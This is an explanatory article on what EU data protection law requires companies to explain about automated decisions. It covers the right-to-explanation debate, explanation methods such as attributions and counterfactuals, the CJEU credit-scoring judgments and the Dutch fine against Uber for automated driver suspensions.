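# Explaining AI Models under Data Protection Law, and How This Relates to Interpretability for Safety

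## What data protection law asks to be explained, and what interpretability research explains

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about living people. The main such law in Europe is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right to information when an organisation leaves an important decision about them to a machine. Many of these machines now run models that learned their rules from data, and the people who built the models often cannot state those rules. Giving people this information therefore raises the technical problem of how to explain what a model does.

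Interpretability researchers work on the same problem for other reasons. Interpretability is how well people can understand a model's inner workings. Part of the field, safety interpretability, studies those workings to find faults, hidden aims or dangerous behaviour. Explainability is how well someone can explain a particular output or decision in words its audience understands. Lawyers mostly ask for explainability and safety researchers mostly for interpretability, and the two overlap less than the use of the word "explanation" for both suggests.

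### The basic terms

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. A name is personal data, and so is a location trail or an online identifier if someone could work out whose it is. The recitals in *GDPR recitals and articles* (2017) exclude data about companies and the dead. Under another recital, protection should not depend on the techniques an organisation uses, so being hard to interpret does not exempt a neural network.

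Processing covers almost anything done with personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting and erasing it. Running an applicant's details through a model is processing. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it is legally responsible for the processing. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. If a bank hires a software firm to score loan applicants on the bank's terms, the bank is the controller and the firm is its processor.

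Every controller needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and Article 6 lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows processing without consent if it is necessary for an interest of the controller or a third party and the person's rights do not outweigh that interest. Companies rely on this basis heavily, but public authorities may not use it for their official tasks.

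In each country, a data protection authority, such as the Dutch AP or the UK's ICO, enforces the law. Fines under the GDPR can reach 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The GDPR also applies to companies based outside the EU if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, which matters because many large AI developers are American.

### Articles 13 to 15 and 22

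The rules on explaining automated decisions are in four articles and one recital. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, guide courts in interpreting the articles but are not binding by themselves.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | The controller collects data from the person | Notice of the automated decision-making and information about its logic |
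| Article 14(2)(g) | The controller gets the data from somewhere else | The same, within a month at the latest |
| Article 15(1)(h) | The person asks | The same, normally within a month and free of charge |
| Article 22(3) | The controller relies on a contract or explicit consent to automate a decision | Human intervention, a chance to give a view, and a way to contest the decision |
| Recital 71 (not binding) | An automated decision falls under one of Article 22's exceptions | The safeguards of Article 22(3), plus an explanation of the decision |

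Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require the controller to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the decision-making for the person. Lawyers have disputed this wording, and "logic involved" is the closest these articles come to a duty to explain a model.

Article 22 defines the decisions at issue. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since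 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, according to *Automated individual decision-making* on the reference site Eduverse.

Article 22 therefore has three conditions, each less clear than it looks: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and its effects must be significant.

The GDPR does not define "decision". In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) ask whether sending someone a targeted advert counts as one, since the person can ignore it and it binds nobody. But they also point to the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's example of adverts for help with criminal arrests that appeared beside "black-sounding" names. One such advert does little to one person, but the pattern harms a whole group, and an individual right is poorly suited to detecting that harm.

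As for "solely", Edwards and Veale think few systems make important decisions without any human involvement. Whether the article applies therefore depends on how much the human has to do. If a token approval were enough, any company could avoid the article by having an employee click through each decision. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, object that this reading would leave the provisions "nearly purposeless". They cite draft guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, under which the reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the outcome. That test was later applied to Uber's automatic suspension of drivers.

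Recital 71, in the official text available from Poland's data protection authority, UODO, gives two examples of the third condition: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Edwards and Veale report that the legal scholars Mendoza and Bygrave thought advertising could never be significant enough to meet the condition, while European regulators thought it could.

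The controller must give information about the logic "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. Edwards and Veale suspect that the right of access in Article 15 extends beyond fully automated decisions. The wording allows that reading, but it clearly requires the controller to give this information only in the Article 22 cases.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

The EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR replaced, already gave people a right to know the logic of automatic processing, but hardly anyone litigated it. The GDPR revived interest in this right, and between 2016 and 2018 a small group of scholars argued over what the new text required.

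Goodman and Flaxman started the debate over a right to explanation with *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (2016). They told machine learning researchers that the law would let users demand an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They said an adequate explanation would at least relate the model's inputs to its predictions, so that people could ask whether an applicant from a minority was less likely to get a loan, or which features mattered most. The paper's legal analysis was thin. Selbst and Powles compared its versions and found that Goodman and Flaxman based the claim first on Recital 71 and later on Articles 13 and 14.

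Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied in much more detail in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. A credit scoring company can tell an applicant in advance what types of data the system considers and what lenders do with the score, but it can normally tell her how the system weighted her own data only after the decision. Articles 13 and 14 take effect when the controller obtains the data, usually before any decision, so in their view these articles can require only a general explanation. They concluded that Article 15 adds no right to reasons for a specific decision either, and that people have only a limited "right to be informed".

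Wachter and colleagues' strongest evidence is the drafting history. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed a binding right to an explanation of the decision, inside what became Article 22. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested placing it in a recital instead, and the final text followed the Council. Wachter and colleagues read this as a deliberate choice, and they cite the EU court's case law that a recital cannot create a legal rule. Their argument is hard to rebut for Article 22, but it is weaker for Article 15, where the legislators kept a binding duty to give meaningful information and left open what "meaningful" means.

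Selbst and Powles based their argument on that duty. They agreed that Article 22 alone contains no right to explanation, but found one in Articles 13 to 15, "whether one uses the phrase or not". They considered information meaningful if a person without technical training could use it. At the least, someone refused by an automated system should be able to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They preferred this functional test to a fixed list of contents because a list might rule out useful models that people could explain in some other way.

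Selbst and Powles also attacked the distinction between explaining the system and explaining a decision. A trained model is generally deterministic: the same input gives the same output. Someone with a complete explanation of the model and the applicant's data could therefore work out the reasons for her result. This is right in principle, but nobody provides complete explanations, and a partial one can easily describe the system without helping the applicant understand her result. They allowed in a footnote that systems with randomised outputs might one day prove useful. Chatbots are now such systems, since they usually pick each word partly by chance.

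Both camps accepted that a controller must explain something, but they disagreed over whether a refused applicant should get a general description or enough information to contest her own refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the wording of Article 15 in *Case C‑203/22* (2025), a dispute over a credit score.

Edwards and Veale worried that the right might not be worth much even if it existed. In *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017) they called the search for it "at best distracting", and they gave their reasons in a later article. Requesting one's own data takes time and persistence, and in practice mainly journalists and insiders do it well. An explanation often arrives too late to help the person who asked. It may also miss the problem, because bias often shows only across many people's results, and each applicant sees only her own. Edwards and Veale feared a "transparency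 fallacy", in which the right seems to offer a remedy but nothing improves.

They put more hope in duties that fall on the controller before anyone complains. The main duty here is to carry out an impact assessment, which Article 35 requires before high-risk processing. This written analysis of the risks to people gives the controller a reason to understand its model, even if no customer asks about it.

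### Four ways to explain a model

The legal text prescribes no method, so it helps to know what the available methods produce. A hypothetical lender uses a model that estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a loan and refuses anyone below 80%. The average applicant scores 85%, but one applicant scores 70% and is refused.

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output. For this applicant it might assign minus 12 points to her income, minus 6 to a recent change of address and plus 3 to a clean payment record, which adds up to the 15-point gap between her score and the average. SHAP, a common method, uses a calculation from game theory. It adds the inputs in every possible order, measures how much each one shifts the score when it is added, and averages the shifts. Software usually approximates this, because the number of combinations grows very quickly. LIME,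 another common method, creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. Goodman and Flaxman already saw promise in this kind of research, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Attributions are less reliable when inputs move together. If income and postcode are closely linked, the points assigned to each depend partly on the method and its settings.

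A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision. For example, with an income of 31,000 euros instead of 27,000, the applicant would have got the loan. To find one, software searches for the smallest change in the inputs that changes the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) argues for this approach under the GDPR, starting from the serious barriers to explaining a model's internal logic, including the lack of a binding right to such explanations and the difficulty of explaining complex systems at all. A refused applicant may well find a counterfactual more useful than a table of how much each input contributed to the decision. But several counterfactuals are usually true at once, so the lender can choose which to give, and none reveals how the model treats other people.

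Research on internal mechanisms studies the computation inside a model. A neural network processes an input in successive layers, each of which computes a large set of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that match recognisable concepts and trace how one pattern leads to the next. They then test their account by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Goodman and Flaxman asked in 2016 what hope there was of explaining a large neural network's learned weights. There is now some hope, and AI developers study language models this way before releasing them, but the resulting explanations are partial.

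A probe is a more modest tool, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one, researchers run examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, through the model and save the activations. They then train the classifier, often just a weighted sum with a cut-off, to tell the two groups apart. The probe can then classify new requests from their activations as the model handles them, with little extra computation. A working probe shows that the activations carry information about harmfulness, but not that the model uses it.

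Anyone who can run a model repeatedly with altered inputs can produce attributions and counterfactuals. Mechanism studies and probes require access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. The EU's AI Act, a separate law, distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* explains that Article 86 of the act lets people ask the deployer to explain the part an AI system played in a decision. So the deployer may have to give an explanation without the access that mechanism studies and probes need.

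### Three audiences

A person affected by a decision wants to know whether it was correct and what she can do about it, and mathematics rarely helps her. In the draft guidelines that Selbst and Powles quote, regulators preferred information about the categories of data and why they were relevant. They said the controller should also provide the complex mathematical explanation where experts need it to verify how the process works.

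Those experts belong to another audience, the organisation that has to understand or repair its own system. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) separates EU rules by audience. It links the information rights of Article 15 to individuals and the goal of transparency, and the auditing of algorithms to designers, programmers and certifiers, who aim to improve the model. The two audiences' needs are connected because a controller cannot give individuals reasons it does not have. IAPP's *Why controllers are accountable for automatic decision making under the GDPR* concludes from this that the controller's algorithm must not be a black box to the controller. Article 5(2) also supports this by requiring the controller to be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's principles, including fairness and accuracy.

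People who check a model for danger, such as a developer's safety team or an outside evaluator, may want to know whether it has hidden goals or would help someone build a weapon. Their findings need not concern any particular person and would be of no use to the refused loan applicant. Articles 13 to 15 give people in this role no right to information. The rest of the GDPR can still apply to their work, because a safety team that studies real users' conversations is processing personal data, even if it has no interest in who wrote them.

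### Four questions for every case

Whether an explanation of a model falls under data protection law, and what follows if it does, depends on four questions.

1. Does anyone process personal data? Edwards and Veale give the example of a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian after processing only traffic and road conditions. Few failures call more urgently for an explanation, and the GDPR may have nothing to do with it.

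2. Does the system make a decision about a person, with significant effects and no meaningful human involvement? If not, the firm duty to explain the logic involved falls away. The need for a legal basis remains, and so does the duty to assess high risks.

3. Who is the controller? The answer depends on who decides why and how to process the data. It can be the company that built the model, the company that uses it, or both for different parts of the work.

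4. To whom does the controller owe the explanation? A customer can demand information under Article 15, and a data protection authority can demand proof of compliance. A safety researcher who wants to see inside the model has no such claim under the GDPR and depends on the developer's permission or on some other law.

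## A credit score the company had to explain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the company had arrived at that result. Her case eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is now the main judgment on what a controller has to explain under Article 15 of the GDPR.

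### How the case reached the CJEU

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order before Austria's Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019. By then it had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The court found that she could not understand from this how the score was produced.

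That ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing further. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK then sued the city before the Vienna Administrative Court. To enforce the order to explain, the court had to specify exactly what the company must hand over.

The court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of four items:

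- the personal data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data got the same value (for instance, if everyone between 25 and 30 counted alike)

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, which would require a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own.

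The information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. This discrepancy gave the Vienna court a reason to care whether the information could be checked. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful", whether it must be good enough for the person to contest the decision, whether she must be able to verify it, and what happens if the company claims a trade secret.

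### When a score is itself a decision

The CJEU first put the case on hold because another scoring dispute raised the more basic question of whether a credit agency makes a decision at all. An agency can argue that it only supplies a number and that its client decides. If that is right, the agency has no firm duty to explain the logic involved. The client does make a decision, but it often cannot explain the score because the agency keeps its method secret. The applicant could then get no explanation from either company.

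Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a consumer who was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. He asked the agency to explain the logic behind the score and erase his data. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* quotes the court, which called such a score a "probability value" concerning a person's ability to meet payment commitments. The CJEU held that calculating this value automatically is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract.

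Whether the score counts as a decision therefore depends on how the client uses it. It does if a phone company's software turns away everyone below a threshold, but it probably doesn't if a loan officer considers the score as one item among many.

A credit agency and the company using its score can both be making automated decisions in the same transaction. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian case involving the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, whose system accepted or rejected customers automatically. The Austrian authority let the supplier rely on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, but reprimanded it for saying too little about the logic of its decisions. KSV1870 had no contract with the complainant, no legal authorisation and no explicit consent, so the authority barred it from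 calculating scores about the complainant for automated decisions unless the complainant consents.

Courts have since required evidence that the score mattered. In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the OLG Nürnberg, a German appeal court, considered a merely possible influence on the lender insufficient. Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), reached the same result in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019, and its system could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if a score was poor. A lower court thought this possibility sufficient. The agency appealed, objecting to a duty that would arise if it had "somehow, somewhere, at some time" perhaps contributed to an automated decision. It won because the lower court had not established whether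 the company made any decision about the man or how that decision affected him.

This limit makes the right harder to use. The mail-order company knows whether the score determined its decision, but the man was asking the credit agency. CK did not have this difficulty, since the operator had refused her because of her credit assessment.

The threshold for requiring an explanation is lower for consumer loans. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive a lender must explain its assessment if automated processing of personal data was merely "involved". He adds that the AI Act's right to an explanation does not apply where other EU law already provides one.

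### What the CJEU required

The CJEU first compared the different language versions of Article 15, which are all equally binding. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and to "relevant" in Romanian, while the English and German words can refer to how intelligible the information is or to its value. The court decided that these meanings complement each other. For "logic", the Czech and Polish texts use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the court used both in its definition. A person can require the controller to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" when it used her data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile.

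The court based this mainly on the purpose of the information. A person cannot properly use her Article 22 right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15 therefore gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. This largely settles the academic dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The court also relied on Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, even though the recital is not binding.

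The CJEU did not adopt much of the expert's list as a general standard. It held that a controller does not meet its duty merely by communicating a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court did not forbid companies to hand over a formula, but it cited regulators' guidelines that do not necessarily require them to disclose the full algorithm. The explanation must allow the person to understand which of her data the system used, and the controller cannot excuse itself by saying that the system is too complicated.

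The court also said that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to give CK counterfactual information, meaning how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This wording leaves the choice to the national court, so the ruling neither requires counterfactuals nor guarantees that they will always be enough.

The court did not say how CK could find out whether Dun & Bradstreet's explanation is true. The Advocate General, an independent adviser who may propose an answer before the CJEU decides a case of this kind, had proposed that the explanation should let the person verify objectively that the method and criteria led to the result. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, drew attention to this demanding part of his proposal. The court adopted his "genuine right to an explanation" but did not repeat this test. It said that CK could check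 her personal data under the general right of access, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why the actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

In EU law, a trade secret is information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if access would compromise a trade secret.

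The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a country cannot fix the result in advance. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. Secrecy can justify withholding some information, but it should not lead to a refusal to provide any.

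The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of comparison scores the expert wanted. A judge could use those scores to check whether the company had applied its rule consistently, without revealing the names to CK.

In principle, this arrangement protects both sides reasonably well. The authority's staff are bound by professional secrecy, so the company can defend its method without publishing it. But the applicant has to trust an official's reading of material she may never see, and the official needs enough technical knowledge to notice if the company's plain-language account does not match its formula.

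In LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court went further in the applicant's favour. It held that a credit agency must disclose which inputs affected a woman's score, how they affected it and how much weight each had, and that trade secrecy did not justify withholding this information. It also awarded her 3,000 euros for non-material harm.

### What changed in Austria

Two weeks after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade body for credit agencies that it expected a high standard of explanation. A general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to address the individual's own case. The authority mentioned counterfactual information as one possibility and reminded agencies that they could be fined. This was stricter than some earlier rulings. Górski reports that courts in Amsterdam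 and Austria had allowed companies to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases.

On 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court applied the new standard in a case brought by a different complainant. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that a credit agency had answered an access request in 2018 with three pages and denied making any automated decisions. It emerged during the proceedings that the agency had passed on two scores to other companies, a rating of 2.02 and a "traffic light" score of 2, both of which meant very good creditworthiness.

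By then the agency had explained a fair amount about its method. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), an earlier order in the same case, summarises the explanation. The inputs included payment history, debt collection, insolvency, data about connected businesses, age and vocational training. Income, payment behaviour and line of business mattered most. The agency assumed that young people had a higher risk of default and gave them worse scores. It called the calculation itself and any further detail on weighting a trade secret.

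The court still found the agency in breach. According to PPC Land, the agency had not shown which information was secret, and had not submitted it for the balancing exercise despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to explain the procedure and principles it had applied, and to state more precisely what it used each kind of data for, because phrases such as "providing credit information" were too vague.

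A court might decide that case differently now. Under the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's later rulings, the lower court would have to identify an actual decision with a significant effect before ordering an explanation. The complainant's scores were very good, and PPC Land mentions no refusal. The agency had argued that a decision about which payment methods to offer would not have seriously disadvantaged the complainant anyway.

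### Three disclosures to the same applicant

None of these courts published a worked explanation that a company could copy. An invented example shows what the standard involves. A phone company calculates

Score = 500 + 20 × years at current address − 60 × missed payments

and accepts anyone who scores at least 560. One applicant has lived at her address for three years and missed one payment. She scores 500 + 60 − 60 = 500, so the system refuses her. The average applicant has five years at the same address and 0.5 missed payments, and scores 500 + 100 − 30 = 570.

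| Disclosure | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|
| Formula | The equation above |
| Attributions | Compared with the average score of 570, her time at the address cost her 40 points and her payment record cost her 30 |
| Counterfactuals | With no missed payment, or with six years at her address, she would have scored 560 and passed |

The formula is complete and short enough for many people to use. Under the judgment, merely handing over a *complex* formula is not enough, so the company could argue that a simple one is acceptable. But she could not tell why she failed without the cut-off and the data the company held about her. If the company adds those and explains the terms in words, it has probably done enough. It could even put the whole rule in a sentence: an applicant needs three years at her address, plus three more for every missed payment. This is mathematically the same rule,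 and almost anyone could check it against her own history.

The attributions come from comparing her with the average applicant. She has lived at her address for two years less than average, which at 20 points a year gives −40. She has half a missed payment more than average, which at 60 points per missed payment gives −30. Together they account for the 70 points between her score and the average. The attributions show which data affected her score and in which direction, as the judgment requires.

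The numbers are easy to misread, though. Removing the missed payment would be enough for her to pass, but her time at the address looks like the bigger problem because the attributions measure her distance from the average, not from the cut-off. If she had the average five years at her address, she would score only 540 and still fail. The attributions also change with the comparison group. If the company compared her with applicants who averaged two years at their address, her three years would add 20 points, although neither her score nor the formula had changed. A company that discloses attributions should therefore state the comparison group and the cut-off, because a list of plus and minus points alone might fail the test of intelligibility.

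Counterfactuals come closest to what the CJEU described, and they are the most useful to her. If she never missed that payment, she knows that correcting the record would reverse the result. If she did miss it, she knows that she would need six years at the address with the same payment record. The company must give her both counterfactuals because the judgment entitles her to understand which of her data the system used. If it mentioned only the missed payment, she would not learn that the system also uses how long she has lived at her address. Two counterfactuals are enough to cover both inputs in this model, but a handful would leave most of a model with fifty inputs undescribed.

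The example also shows why credit agencies plead secrecy. A precise explanation of a simple scoring rule can reveal nearly all of the trade secret. Anyone who has the attributions, the averages and the applicant's own data can recover the formula. Dividing −40 points by −2 years gives 20 points a year, and dividing −30 points by half a missed payment gives −60 points per missed payment. The expert's list of comparison scores would reveal the formula too, since the scores of three suitably different applicants are enough to work out its three unknown numbers.

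### If the model is a neural network

Suppose the company replaces its formula with a neural network that uses 200 inputs and a million learned weights. The network is still a formula, but printing it would be useless to the applicant and would fail the CJEU's test.

The company also can no longer state a short verbal rule. In the network, the effect of each input can depend on the others, so a missed payment might lower this applicant's score by 60 points but lower the score of someone with fifteen years at the same address by only 10. The statement that each missed payment takes off 60 points would therefore be false as a general principle, even though it is true of her. The company can still calculate attributions, but if they come from a simpler stand-in model, as with LIME, they describe that model rather than the procedure the company *actually* applied.

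The change affects counterfactuals least. The company sets the missed payments to zero, runs the network again and reads off the new score. This requires no approximation and no inspection of the network's activations. The CJEU allows national courts to accept this kind of information as sufficient. If a court does, the company can meet its duty to explain a neural network without understanding how the network works inside.

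That is convenient for companies, but it is a minimal reading of "principles". A counterfactual would not reveal that the network uses some postcodes as a sign of ethnic origin unless someone thought to vary the postcode. The Advocate General's test of objective verification would have been harder for companies to meet. AlgoSoc noted the tension between an explanation simple enough for anyone to follow and one exact enough to verify, and thought the test might push companies towards simpler models for important decisions. The court did not adopt the test, so that pressure is weaker, but some remains because a company that chooses a complicated model still has to explain it.

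The problem may be less common in lending than the legal debate implies. Górski cites research in which banks tended to prefer simple models that were accurate enough and that staff could work with. The hard cases are more likely to come from firms that score people on large amounts of behavioural data.

### Does the explanation help anyone?

The legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš holds that the right soothes people without remedying their situation. Edwards and Veale similarly warned of a transparency fallacy. CK's experience gives both views some support. She won in 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her. Even a perfect explanation would not oblige the phone operator to give her a contract. The firmer remedies in the other cases had other legal bases. The ban on KSV1870's scoring rested on Article 22's limits on automated decisions.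 The woman in Bayreuth received damages but had to bear three quarters of the costs of her lawsuit.

But the requests also exposed faults. CK's request led to the discovery that the score she had received contradicted the assessment used against her. In the case decided in May 2025, the complainant learned of scores whose existence the agency had earlier denied. The right works slowly and mostly helps people who are willing to litigate, but it sometimes produces the evidence they need to seek another remedy.

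Górski objects for a different reason. He thinks a refused applicant needs a justification of the decision rather than an explanation of the model. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, meaning how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, meaning the reasons that support it. A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or mood. People expect the written judgment to set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, but they don't expect an account of what happened in the judge's brain. A judge who relied on an expert can't simply say that the expert settled the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on an outside credit score should face a similar expectation.

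Part of Górski's evidence comes from studies, including his own, in which lawyers who saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP were unsure what to make of it. Developers had designed these tools to find bugs and improve models. Górski therefore considers an explanation made up of technical output a "regulatory fiction", in which the company formally complies but the customer learns nothing she can use.

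The invented phone company illustrates his point. None of the three disclosures explains why someone who moved house recently should be a worse customer. The company might answer that people who had moved recently defaulted more often in its past records. The applicant could then object that this penalises tenants and young people, or that it has little to do with her finances. The Consumer Credit Directive would give her a legal argument, since it requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The regulators' guidelines on the GDPR also support this argument, because they emphasise why data are relevant.

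Górski is right that an explanation without reasons leaves out much of what a person would want to argue about, but his comparison with judges has a weakness. A court's written reasons are the official basis of its verdict, and a higher court can overturn the verdict if they are bad. A lender's reasons may be a justification that someone made up after the software produced the decision. Dun & Bradstreet's statement that it had weighted CK's data equally sounded reasonable but did not account for the result. That kind of answer might be enough if the law required only a persuasive justification, but the words "actually applied" rule it out.

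This matters more if machines write the justifications. Górski suggests that a language model could draft them from the applicant's file and the output of explanation tools. He acknowledges that such models make things up, and proposes supporting them with a layer of logical rules. The letters would be easy to read, but somebody would still have to check that the reasons in them were the ones that affected the score. The applicant can't argue that her address should not have counted unless she knows that it did, so the justification depends on an accurate explanation.

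### Whether the right reaches a model's internals

The person who makes the request is entitled to an explanation, in plain language, of which of her data the company used and how its procedure used them to produce her result. It must tell her enough about the principles behind the procedure for her to contest the result. Weights, activations and code would usually not meet this standard because she could not understand them, and she has no general right to inspect the model's internals.

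The company may still need to look inside its system. Testing from the outside is often enough to produce an honest explanation, and a simple formula has little hidden to find. But the judgment requires the explanation to be true, so if the outcome contradicts the explanation, as in CK's case, the company has to find out what its system really did. With a neural network, tests on altered inputs might not settle that, and the company's engineers might have to trace the computation itself.

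A company that claims trade secrecy must still show the authority or court the information it wants to withhold, which can include the formula or the model's weights. The GDPR also lets an authority demand any information it needs for its tasks. A regulator that received the weights would still need someone who could interpret them. None of the decisions on credit scores ordered a company to study a network's activations.

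## Uber's automatic suspension of drivers

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software blocked some European drivers from its app for suspected fraud or low passenger ratings. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. Uber's fraud checks protected passengers from paying for needless detours, so the dispute is relevant to any company that uses software to stop harmful behaviour.

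### The fine and Uber's defence

The investigation began after 171 French drivers complained to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which filed a complaint on their behalf in 2020 with the CNIL, the French data protection authority. Because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, the Dutch authority, the AP, led the investigation under the GDPR. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP counted temporary deactivation for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivation for low ratings, as automated decisions, and found that no human took part in any of them. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of suspected fraud: taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

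The AP found that Uber had breached Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions. It also found a breach of Article 13, because Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decision-making. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national data protection authorities coordinate their work, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber has since ended both breaches.

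Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, of 1.2 billion euros. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that Uber's fine is about 1.85% of its 2025 revenue of 44.5 billion euros, compared with a legal maximum of 4%. The AP has not said how much of the fine is for the automated decisions and how much is for the lack of information.

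Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes some of the facts. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that staff reviewed these cases before any permanent deactivation, and that it never automated permanent deactivation. The last claim contradicts the AP's finding about low ratings. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes the company as saying the AP examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

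Uber also says few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and excludes everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The number of complainants, 171, is not a reliable total either, because their complaint also concerned other matters, such as transfers of data outside the EU. The AP has not published its own count.

Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 there was no final court decision. Even if Uber proves that staff reviewed every permanent deactivation, the temporary suspensions will still be at issue. Uber reportedly defends those mainly on the grounds that they were short. A court may therefore have to decide how long someone must go without income before the effect is "similarly significant" to a legal one.

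### What counts as human involvement

The AP found that the suspensions involved no human review. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had a human review to assess in April 2023, when it ruled on four drivers whom Uber had permanently removed for alleged fraud.

The court used the test in WP251, the European regulators' guidelines on automated decisions, first adopted in October 2017 and finalized in February 2018. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it, the decision is still solely automated.

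On paper, Uber's procedure for deactivating drivers included human review. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes software that checked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of a risk team then reviewed the results, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that both employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this procedure as meaningful human intervention.

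The appeal court disagreed in the cases of three drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam* quotes its finding that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The reviewers worked in Kraków, and Uber had not established their qualifications or knowledge. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, Uber also gave no examples or numbers of cases in which its team had spoken with the driver before deciding.

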